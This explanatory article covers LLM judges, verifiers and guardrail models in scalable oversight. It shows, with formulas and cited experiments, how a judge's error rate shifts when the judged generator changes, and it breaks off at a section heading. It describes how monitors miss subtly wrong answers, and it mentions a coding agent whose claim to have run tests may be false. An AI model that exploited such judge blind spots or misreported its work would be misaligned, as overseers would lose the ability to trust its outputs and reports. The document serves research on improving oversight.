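# LLM judges in scalable oversight when the judged model changes

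## What is an LLM judge, and on what is its error rate measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares or classifies the outputs of another model, the generator. Developers use judges to train models, pick the best of several answers, stop unsafe replies before they reach a user, and grade models in tests. Judges make mistakes, so anyone relying on one needs to estimate its error rate. The usual method is to collect outputs from a particular generator, establish the correct verdict on each, and count the judge's errors. If a developer later replaces that generator, the measured error rate still describes the judge's performance on the old generator's outputs.

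LLM judges are one response to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose outputs people cannot check fully because there are too many or they are too hard. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gave an early description of the first difficulty, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its user would ideally rate each cleaning after a few hours of inspection, but nobody has time to do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether any dirt is visible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that uses the term "amplified oversight" instead, illustrates the second difficulty with a model that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that one such contract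 does what the client wanted, but if a second model points to a few faulty lines, a person can check those quickly.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The two statements are consistent if "protocol" means a structured scheme such as debate, in which two models argue against each other before a judge. The simpler arrangement of one model checking another is already common.

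### The jobs judges do

A reward model provides the scores used to train a generator. To build one, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer, and developers fine-tune a language model on those preferences (train it further on that data) until it can score any output. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator to produce outputs with higher scores. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward model can also serve as a verifier.

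A verifier classifies a generator's answers as correct or incorrect, mostly once the generator is in use. The generator produces many answers to one question, and the verifier discards those it classifies as wrong or picks the best one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the generator writes 64 solutions to each problem. The verifier, an ordinary language model, reads each solution without an answer key, reasons in writing, and ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect". Only the solutions it marks "Correct" are kept.

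Guardrail models sit between a generator and its users. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard read a prompt or a reply, compare it with a list of hazards, and output a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The surrounding system then blocks the reply, lets it through or escalates it. Shah and colleagues expect such monitoring to be layered, with a monitor that is cheap to run reading everything and passing suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and more expensive one.

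In evaluation, a judge takes the place of a human marker. The judge in *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, decides whether a response meets each criterion in an expert rubric. *CompassVerifier* (2025) distinguishes judges that are given a reference answer, whose task is close to matching, from judges that must assess the response without one.

The verdict can be a score for a single response, a yes or no, or a choice between two responses. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this last form, pairwise choice, the dominant use of LLM judges. Pairwise choice suits collecting preferences, but grading and educational feedback need a score that means something on its own, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes. In the experiments of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training a generator with a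 pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training it with a judge that scores one answer at a time, given the same computing resources.

These forms are easy to convert into one another. Comparing two scores gives a pairwise choice, and applying a threshold to a score gives a yes or no. A score can also be obtained from a guardrail that only writes "safe" or "unsafe". *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) does this by taking the probabilities that the model assigns to the two labels and rescaling them to sum to one.

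The order of the two responses in a pair can sway a judge, so Tan and colleagues present every pair twice, once in each order, and count inconsistent verdicts as errors. Under that rule, a judge that guessed at random each time would be right on only a quarter of the pairs, so a pairwise accuracy somewhat below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing.

### Judge risk

Lamb and colleagues set out the objects needed to say exactly what a judge's error rate is. There is a prompt distribution $D$, the mix of requests that the system receives. There is a generator $G$, which answers a prompt $x$ with a response $y$; since language models usually sample their words at random, $G$ defines a probability $G(y \mid x)$ for each possible response. Drawing a prompt from $D$ and letting $G$ answer it gives a prompt-response pair, and the distribution of such pairs is the generator-induced distribution:

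$$P_{D,G}(x, y) = D(x)\, G(y \mid x).$$

The ground-truth function $z^*$ returns the correct verdict on a pair: 1 if the response meets the criterion (the proof is valid, the reply is safe) and 0 if it does not. The judge $h$ reads the same pair and tries to return the same value. A loss function $\ell$ says how bad a given mistake is, and judge risk is the expected loss:

$$R_G(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_{D,G}}\big[\ell(h(x,y),\, z^*(x,y))\big].$$

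Under 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, $R_G$ is the probability that the judge errs. For judges that output probabilities, Lamb and colleagues also use the Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). If a reply is safe, a judge that gives it a 0.9 probability of being safe has a loss of 0.01, and one that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 0.64. For a pairwise judge, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the definitions are otherwise the same. The subscript in $R_G$ matters because a judge's risk is defined only on the outputs of a particular $G$ answering prompts from a particular $D$.

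Evaluators cannot compute the expectation directly, so they average the loss over a labelled sample. The average is a fair estimate if the sampling is independent, meaning that each pair is a separate draw from the same $P_{D,G}$ that the judge will work on. For example, a sample of a thousand pairs should contain replies to a thousand randomly chosen requests, rather than a hundred replies to each of ten requests. The condition allows harmful content. Egida, one of the datasets that Lamb and colleagues use, consists of attempts to trick models into harmful answers, which is fine as long as the judge will see the same mixture in deployment.

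The ground truth $z^*$ can itself be wrong. For Egida, it is the majority vote of five human annotators. For the mathematics problems in Zhou and colleagues, it comes from an automatic answer checker with a language model as backup, because the checker alone marks some correct answers wrong. A judge's error rate is therefore often measured partly against the verdicts of another judge.

Risk lumps two kinds of mistake together. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. A verifier that accepts 90 of 100 valid proofs and rejects 60 of 100 invalid ones has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.6. If a fraction $p$ of the generator's responses are correct, the 0-1 risk is

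$$R_G(h) = p\,(1 - \text{TPR}) + (1 - p)(1 - \text{TNR}).$$

With $p = 0.8$, the verifier in the example errs on 16% of responses. Many published accuracies come from samples that researchers have rebalanced. Zhou and colleagues test verifiers on four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem where they can, and report balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR. On that measure the same verifier scores 0.75, an error of 25%. Both figures are correct, but only the 16% figure measures how often the verifier errs on the generator's actual output.

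### A new generator or new prompts

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, give the example of an image classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes in photographs and then has to do so in paintings. Such failures can be hard to notice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that do badly on noisy ones but are still highly confident in their wrong answers.

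Covariate shift, which Liu and colleagues call individual selection bias, is the special case in which the inputs change in frequency while the correct label for each input stays the same. A change of generator fits this description if $z^*$ depends only on the prompt and the response. For example, a new model may write a certain flawed proof ten times as often as the old one did, but the proof is just as flawed. Rewriting a safety policy causes a different kind of shift, because the same reply can go from acceptable to unacceptable. A change of generator can also fall outside covariate shift. If a coding agent reports that it ran the tests and the judge sees only the report, the same sentence may be true from one generator and false from another, so the correct verdict on the visible text changes with the generator.

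What counts as a change of generator is broader than a new product name. For Lamb and colleagues the generator stays fixed only while all of the following do:

- its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that a new release or a further round of fine-tuning counts as a change;
- its decoding procedure, for instance the temperature, which sets how random the choice of words is;
- its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

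A generator can also be a mixture of models. The responses in Egida come from ten open-weight models, and Lamb and colleagues treat this fixed mixture as a single generator. An error guarantee for the mixture does not transfer to any one model in it. By the same logic, a service that routes requests among several models changes its generator whenever it changes the share of requests each one receives.

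Lamb and colleagues add the condition that the prompt distribution stays the same, but a change in the prompts is a different event from a change in the judged model. Singh and colleagues separate the two by splitting the judge's input into a question distribution ($D$ in the notation above) and a response distribution ($G(\cdot \mid x)$). The question distribution covers subject and difficulty, such as school mathematics or olympiad mathematics. The response distribution covers the generator's style, its abilities and the quirks of its model family. This split allows controlled experiments in which Singh and colleagues can put the same questions to older and newer generators, or keep the generators and test a judge on questions absent from its training data.

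The relative weight of the two parts varies across the four safety datasets that Lamb and colleagues use to certify guardrails, which means computing an upper limit on the guardrails' risk. The sample sizes are those available for certification.

| Dataset | What the judge assesses | Source of the responses | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | Response | Ten open-weight models | 792 |
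| OpenAI Moderation | Prompt only | None | 1,344 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompt and response | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 28,984 |
| BeaverTails | Response | Alpaca-7B | 300,567 |

OpenAI Moderation involves no generator, so the judge's risk on it can change only if what users write changes. Aegis 2.0 labels a conversation unsafe if either the prompt or the reply is unsafe, so a harmful prompt determines the label whatever the generator replies. A change of generator can affect every example in BeaverTails, because they all concern replies by Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. BeaverTails is also by far the largest sample of the four, with 300,567 examples.

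Outside experiments, the two distributions usually change together. People bring harder tasks to a more capable model. In a long conversation, the generator's earlier replies also become part of its later prompts, so changing the generator changes the prompts too.

### Judges that nobody fine-tuned

Many judges are general-purpose models that are prompted with written instructions and have no judge-specific training. Unlike fine-tuned judges, these prompted judges did not learn from a particular generator's outputs, but they have the same problem because their error rates are still measured on some generator's outputs. *RTLC* (2026), for instance, presents a way of prompting Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge better without fine-tuning, and measures the judge's accuracy on 350 pairs of answers, all by GPT-4o.

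The choice of judge can also depend on which model generated the responses. To select a grader, *PRBench* had candidate models and two human experts mark responses to 101 tasks. Average agreement between o4-mini and the experts was 0.603 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. *PRBench* chose o4-mini because it was cheap and about as good as the alternatives. Every response in that comparison came from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result is good evidence of how well o4-mini grades those two models but weaker evidence of how well it would grade their successors.

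Tan and colleagues tested a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge on answer pairs from two models. It chose correctly on 64.3% of the pairs written by GPT-4o and 44.8% of those written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. The change of generator may not explain the whole drop, because the questions changed too. The method keeps only questions that the generator sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and these differ between the two models. The set for GPT-4o had 350 questions (98 on reasoning), and the set for Claude had 270 (51 on reasoning).

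Citation checking shows a similar dependence. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested three language models on spotting fabricated references and grouped the results by how the references were fabricated. The models caught 92% to 100% of the adversarial fakes, but only 66% to 73% of those generated by a language model. Validating these checkers only on the adversarial fakes would suggest that they miss at most 8% of fabricated references, even though they miss 27% to 34% of the model-generated ones.

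## Why does a judge's error rate change when the generator changes?

*HALLMARK* used the same three models to check both groups of fake references, so only the references differed. Changing the generator affects a judge in the same way. The judge still tends to misjudge the same kinds of output, but the new generator produces them more or less often than the old one did.

### The error set

Take a judge $h$ that always returns the same verdict on the same input. The prompt-response pairs that it gets wrong form its error set:

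$$E_h = \{(x,y) : h(x,y) \neq z^*(x,y)\}.$$

This set depends on the judge and on the correct verdicts, but not on the generator. Under 0-1 loss, judge risk is therefore the probability that a fresh prompt and the generator's answer to it land in the error set:

$$R_G(h) = P_{D,G}(E_h) = \sum_{(x,y) \in E_h} D(x)\,G(y \mid x).$$

If a developer replaces generator A with generator B while the prompts stay the same, the risk changes by

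$$R_B(h) - R_A(h) = \sum_{(x,y) \in E_h} D(x)\,\big[B(y \mid x) - A(y \mid x)\big].$$

A perfect judge has an empty error set, so its risk is zero whatever the generator. An imperfect judge's risk moves whenever B gives the pairs in the error set a different total probability from A, even though the correct verdict on every pair is the same as before. (A judge that samples its reasoning may answer differently on a second run. Each pair then counts in proportion to the chance of a wrong verdict, and the rest of the argument is the same.)

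Some of a judge's errors can follow a simple pattern. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, including an audit that found a mathematics checker accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A generator that seldom misses by exactly one would almost never trigger this fault, so testing the checker on its answers would probably not reveal it. The fault could appear regularly with a generator that often makes off-by-one errors.

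### A better generator with a worse error rate

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers. It accepts 4% of obviously wrong answers and 60% of subtly wrong ones, which read like sound solutions. Generator A's answers are 50% correct, 45% obviously wrong and 5% subtly wrong, while generator B's are 70% correct, 10% obviously wrong and 20% subtly wrong. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any judge.

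| Kind of answer | Judge's error rate | Answers per 100 from A | Judge errors on A | Answers per 100 from B | Judge errors on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 70 | 3.5 |
| Obviously wrong | 4% | 45 | 1.8 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Subtly wrong | 60% | 5 | 3.0 | 20 | 12.0 |
| All | | 100 | 7.3 | 100 | 15.9 |

B answers correctly 70% of the time and A 50%, but judge risk is more than twice as high for B, at 15.9% compared with 7.3% for A. Almost all of the increase comes from subtly wrong answers, which add 9 errors per hundred.

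Accepted answers from B are also wrong more often than those from A. The judge accepts 52.3 of every hundred answers from A, and 4.8 of those (about 9%) are wrong. It accepts 78.9 of every hundred from B, and 12.4 of those (about 16%) are wrong. Someone who sees only accepted answers would therefore find A more accurate than B, even though A supplies fewer correct accepted answers (47.5 per hundred against 66.5).

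Zhou and colleagues observed a milder version of this with real models. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

A developer who had tested the judge only on A might forecast its error rate on B from its true positive rate (0.95) and true negative rate (0.904) on A. Combining these with B's 70% share of correct answers gives a forecast of 6.4%, lower than the judge's error rate on A. The forecast is wrong because the true negative rate is an average over different kinds of wrong answer, and it falls to 0.587 on B, where most wrong answers are subtle.

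Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the response, such as its format. If all of a judge's errors were random, both rates would be the same for B as for A, and the forecast would be right. The judge in the example makes systematic errors, because it is far more likely to accept subtle mistakes than obvious ones.

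A better generator can also lower a judge's risk. If 95% of the generator's answers were correct, 4% obviously wrong and 1% subtly wrong, the same judge's risk would fall to 5.5%.

### A different mix of familiar responses

In the example, A also wrote every kind of answer that B writes, so the risk changes only because the proportions differ.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern across 15 models. Verifiers accepted most correct solutions whichever model wrote them, but they rejected fewer of the wrong solutions from stronger generators (for one verifier, the true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17). Weak generators often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound. To check this explanation on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues had another language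 model look for surface errors, and it found fewer as generators got stronger. That model is also a judge, so it could have missed more errors from stronger generators, but the case studies also support the explanation.

Verifiers also reject correct answers more often on harder problems. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they were checking. When a verifier's own solution is wrong, it may reject a correct answer, and on hard problems 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved such a mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest. A stronger generator solves more hard problems, so more of its correct answers are at risk of wrongful rejection. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of generators largely leaves out this effect because they measured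 acceptance on problems that every generator solved at least once.

The mix of answers a judge sees can depend on the generator's habits as well as its ability. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) used GPT, Grok and Gemini models as both generators and judges. It planted errors in the material that the generators were answering from, and counted how often the judges flagged answers that had adopted the error. When the GPT judge flagged an answer by GPT, it was right 94.0% of the time, compared with 77.9% for answers by Grok. All three judges had their highest precision on GPT's answers and their lowest on Grok's, so favouritism towards its own family does not explain the GPT judge's results. The generators' behaviour is a better explanation, because 176 of the 209 false flags fell on answers that recognised a conflict in the information or declined to answer. A generator that often responds in these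 ways will get more false flags from the same judge.

The share of a judge's warnings that are real also depends on how often the generator's outputs contain faults. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on planted clinical errors and calculated this share. If 1% of cases contained a fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real. At 5%, the figure would be 63%. At both frequencies, the judge is about 33 times as likely to flag a faulty case as a sound one. Switching to a safer generator would therefore make each warning less likely to be real, even if the judge flagged faulty and sound cases at the same rates as before.

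### Responses unlike the training data

A new generator may also write kinds of responses that were absent from the judge's training data. The old generator gave these responses little or no probability, so they contributed almost nothing to the measured risk, and the old test provides little evidence about whether the judge gets them wrong. Gupta and Joshi give an extreme case in which LLM judges approved a response that was just a single colon. Ordinary generators don't answer questions that way, so a test on ordinary answers would miss the fault.

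Reasoning models are a more common case. They write a long thinking trajectory, with false starts and corrections, before giving a final response. Process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, had mostly been trained on final responses. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) reports that these models struggled to score the trajectories reliably, and gives this as the motivation for its own reward model, which is trained on both trajectories and final responses.

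Responses in an unfamiliar style may not cause more errors if the judge has learned what makes an argument valid, but they may if it has learned to associate correctness with a tidy layout. Singh and colleagues found that judges fine-tuned on older generators' responses lost accuracy on newer ones, and that retraining them on newer responses helped. A lack of relevant examples in the original training data would explain this, although limited judge capacity could produce the same result.

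### Limited capacity

A judge with limited capacity cannot get everything right, so it tends to learn to avoid the mistakes that matter most on the training data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same problem in medical prediction, where an over-constrained model may fit the data well only in some regions of the input space.

To put this precisely, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the model class, meaning all the judges that a developer could obtain from a given model and training method. For a prompted judge, it could be all the judges obtainable by rewording the instructions. Let $h_A$ be the judge in this class with the lowest risk on A's outputs, and $h_B$ the one with the lowest risk on B's. By definition,

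$$R_B(h_A) \geq R_B(h_B).$$

Suppose the judge in the worked example has one adjustable setting, its strictness. The lenient setting gives the error rates in the table. A strict setting rejects 14% of correct answers, but accepts only 1% of obviously wrong answers and 15% of subtly wrong ones. On A, the lenient judge errs 7.3% of the time and the strict judge 8.2%. On B, the lenient judge errs 15.9% of the time and the strict judge 12.9%. A small labelled sample from A might leave the developer unsure which setting to choose. With a very large sample from A, the developer would choose the lenient setting, which is worse for B.

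A model class is misspecified if it does not contain the true relationship. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) traces the argument to work by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000 and illustrates misspecification by fitting straight lines to a quadratic curve. If the truth is $x^2$ and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line is $x - 1/6$, with a mean squared error of about 0.006. On inputs between 1 and 2, the error of that line is about 1.34. Another line, $3x - 13/6$, has an error of about 0.006 on those inputs, but ordinary training would not choose it, however much data it had from between 0 and 1.

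*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies the argument to reward models. A reward model typically learns from human comparisons of responses that the generator wrote before reinforcement learning. As training changes the generator, the reward model that best fits the original responses is generally no longer the best one for the current responses. Even unlimited comparisons of the original responses would not remove this difference, and Ackermann and colleagues therefore propose reweighting the reward model's training data.

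It is less clear how much of a real judge's loss comes from limited capacity. If capacity were the main constraint, a judge fine-tuned on newer responses should do noticeably worse on older ones than a judge fine-tuned on those older responses. Singh and colleagues found that such judges did only slightly worse, and sometimes better. In their experiments, a lack of suitable training examples seems the more likely explanation.

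### When more data from the old generator would be enough

More labelled outputs from A would close the gap between the judge's error rates on A and B if the model class contained the true judgment $z^*$ and A's outputs covered B's, meaning that A gives some probability to every response B might write. With enough data from A, training could then find a judge whose error set has zero probability under A, and therefore also under B. Without coverage, a judge could be perfect on A's outputs and wrong on every response that only B writes.

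A similar result holds when the labels are noisy. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof for models that predict probabilities and train on the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what happened. If the model class contains the true probabilities, they minimise the expected loss at every input, so they also minimise the average loss however often each input occurs.

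Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, examine what happens with a finite amount of data. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, ordinary training on the old data alone is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor, if the class contains the truth. A larger shift then costs more data but leaves no permanent gap. In one of their examples, a linear regression with $d$ input variables, the old inputs have mean zero and variance 1, and the new ones have mean $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The bound on the excess error, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, is

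$$\frac{\lVert \alpha \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 d}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled examples. With $d = 100$ and $\sigma = 1$, a shift with $\lVert \alpha \rVert^2 = 900$ raises this bound tenfold, so it takes about ten times as many examples to bring it back down. Ge and colleagues also prove that, if the class does not contain the truth, ordinary training can converge to the wrong answer.

Researchers disagree about whether large language models are flexible enough to meet the first condition. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern model classes nearly contain the true function. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that extra capacity makes a model more robust to shift, but point out that even very flexible classes can be misspecified, for example if they contain only smooth functions and the true function changes abruptly. Correctness often changes abruptly, since one wrong sign can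 invalidate a proof. Ackermann and colleagues assume that a reward model generally cannot represent people's true preferences.

Developers may also deliberately restrict which judges training can reach. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments on BeaverTails, where the generator stayed the same, judges trained with the most compact fine-tuning method had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than judges trained with a standard one, mostly because of this restriction.

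Coverage is easier to satisfy formally than in practice. As Ackermann and colleagues note, a standard language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so any such model formally covers any other. Decoding settings that exclude unlikely words can remove this coverage. Even without such settings, a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly be missing from any real dataset.

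In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured practical coverage by marking out a region containing 90% of a new model's responses and checking what share of the old model's responses fell inside it. For models that differed meaningfully from the old one, the share was only 19% to 49%. They recommend at least 70% before relying on old responses to evaluate a new model, and in their benchmark only near-copies of the old model reached that level.

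## How much accuracy do judges lose on newer and stronger models?

Landesberg and Narayan's coverage figures show how little a new model's responses overlap with an old one's, but to measure how many extra mistakes a judge makes as a result, researchers have to give it older and newer generators' answers to the same questions. Singh and colleagues did this with fine-tuned judges that compare two answers, and the judges lost between 1 and 6 percentage points of accuracy on olympiad-style mathematics. Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers, which assess one answer at a time, and found that some of them miss most of a strong generator's errors. The evidence on safety judges is weaker and, if anything, suggests that they are more accurate on newer models.

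### Judges trained on older and newer generators

Singh and colleagues took their questions from two collections with known answers. DeepScaleR contains about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro contains 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, business and psychology. Nine generators answered each question 20 times. Their pass rates (the share of responses with the right final answer) fell into two groups, which Singh and colleagues call weak and strong. The four weak generators, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B, had pass rates of 0.17 to 0.26 on DeepScaleR and 0.34 to 0.43 on MMLU-Pro. The five strong generators, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, had pass rates of 0.42 to 0.50 on DeepScaleR and 0.56 to 0.69 on MMLU-Pro. The strong generators are also mostly newer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of ability and age.

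Each item for the judge consisted of a question, one correct response and one incorrect response. Both responses came from the same generator, so the judge could not succeed by recognising the style of the better model. The judges started from three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B), and there were three ways of training them:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the judge learns to imitate written verdicts by GPT-4o that chose the correct response;
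- direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to prefer GPT-4o's correct verdicts to its incorrect ones;
- a combination of the two.

For every base model and method, Singh and colleagues trained one judge on 70,000 pairs from weak generators and another on 70,000 from strong ones. They never used a base model's own responses to train or test the judge built from it. On MMLU-Pro they used only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, with 10,000 training pairs per judge.

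The table shows the judges' accuracy, in per cent, on DeepScaleR questions absent from their training data. As in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, a judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct response in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Base model | Method | Weak-trained judge, weak responses | Weak-trained judge, strong responses | Strong-trained judge, weak responses | Strong-trained judge, strong responses |
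|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT+DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT+DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
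| Mistral-24B | SFT+DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Singh and colleagues summarise such results with four measures. Write $\text{Acc}_e(J_t)$ for the accuracy, on responses from group $e$, of a judge trained on responses from group $t$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{FutureProof} &= \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}}) \\
\text{RefreshAdvantage} &= \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) \\
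\text{BackCompatibility} &= \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}}) \\
\text{CompatibilityShift} &= \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})
\end{aligned}$$

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it judges new responses instead of old ones, and RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on the new responses by retraining the judge. BackCompatibility compares the retrained judge's accuracy on old responses with the old judge's. CompatibilityShift compares the retrained judge's accuracy on old responses with its accuracy on new ones. All four metrics are calculated from the same four accuracies, so any three of them determine the fourth.

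| Measure | DeepScaleR, range over 9 judges | DeepScaleR, mean | MMLU-Pro, range over 6 judges | MMLU-Pro, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 | −1.8 to −0.1 | −0.9 |
| RefreshAdvantage | +0.3 to +7.6 | +4.1 | +1.3 to +4.4 | +2.7 |
| BackCompatibility | −3.3 to +2.1 | −1.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 | +0.7 |
| CompatibilityShift | −3.4 to +1.9 | −1.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 | −1.0 |

Every weak-trained judge was less accurate on strong responses. Some of the drops are too small to mean much, because each test set has 2,500 pairs, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 1 point. But most of the drops on DeepScaleR are larger than that, and accuracy fell in all 15 comparisons.

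Retraining on strong responses also helped in all 15 cases. The Ministral-8B judge trained with SFT and DPO together gained the most, with its accuracy on strong responses rising from 53.3% to 60.9%. On DeepScaleR, retraining with SFT alone added at most 2 points, while the other two methods added 4.0 to 7.6 points.

A developer who retrains a judge for a new generator can probably still use it on the old generator's outputs. In the worst case that Singh and colleagues measured, accuracy on those outputs fell by about 3 points.

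It would be natural to read the FutureProof figures as the cost of outdated training data, but the base models showed a similar drop before any judge training. On DeepScaleR they averaged 35.1% on weak responses and 31.6% on strong ones, a gap of 3.5 points. The weak-trained judges had a gap of 3.6. Training on weak responses had raised accuracy by about 19 points on both kinds of response, so what the judges learned from old generators carried over to new ones almost in full. The strong generators' responses were simply harder to judge from the start. (The comparison is rough, since two of the base models scored not far above 25%, which leaves little room for a drop.)

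RefreshAdvantage is a better estimate of how much accuracy judges lose from outdated training data, because it compares two judges on the same responses. It puts the loss at about 4 points on DeepScaleR and 3 on MMLU-Pro. Singh and colleagues suggest that the effects are smaller on MMLU-Pro because it tests knowledge more than reasoning. Another possible reason is that the MMLU-Pro judges had only a seventh as much training data, which could have limited what they gained from newer responses.

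### Which questions the comparison leaves out

A pair needs one correct and one incorrect response, so Singh and colleagues dropped a question for any generator that got it right all 20 times or wrong all 20 times. The share of DeepScaleR questions left ranged from 36% for Gemma-2-9B to 65% for Mistral-Small-24B. The dropped questions were mostly hard ones for weak generators and easy ones for strong generators. Singh and colleagues then kept only the questions that appeared in both the weak and the strong set.

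This last step fixes the problem with Tan and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and Claude, where the questions changed along with the generator. But it leaves mostly medium-difficulty questions, which at least one weak generator sometimes solved and at least one strong generator sometimes missed. It excludes problems that only the new generators can solve, which are a main reason for adopting a new generator. Verifiers reject correct answers more often on hard problems, so a judge could well lose more accuracy on them than the 1 to 6 points measured on medium ones. The step also excludes easy questions, on which a strong generator makes few errors for the judge to miss.

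The pairs also contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, regardless of the generator's pass rate, so the accuracies don't estimate how often a judge would be wrong on either group's normal output.

### Updating an old judge

Developers may prefer to update an existing judge instead of training a new one. To test this, Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained on weak DeepScaleR responses and trained them for one more pass on strong responses. The results on strong responses were mixed:

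| Base model | Weak-trained judge | Same judge after the update | Judge trained only on strong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

The Llama judge gained about half as much as it would have from full retraining. The Mistral-24B judge gained less than a fifth as much, and the Ministral-8B judge gained nothing. Singh and colleagues conclude that continual training gives a more balanced judge than training on either group alone. The accuracy gap between weak and strong responses shrank for all three judges, but for Ministral-8B only because accuracy on weak responses fell by 1.1 points.

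The update may have been too short. It lasted about 1,000 training steps, while a judge trained only on strong responses had 2,800 steps over three passes through the data. The outcome also depended on β, a DPO setting that controls how strongly training keeps the judge close to its starting point. The table uses β = 1.0. At β = 0.1, the updated Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B judges were 1.7 and 3.0 points less accurate on strong responses than before the update. Developers who update a judge this way should therefore test it on the new generator before assuming it has improved.

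### New questions cost as much as new generators

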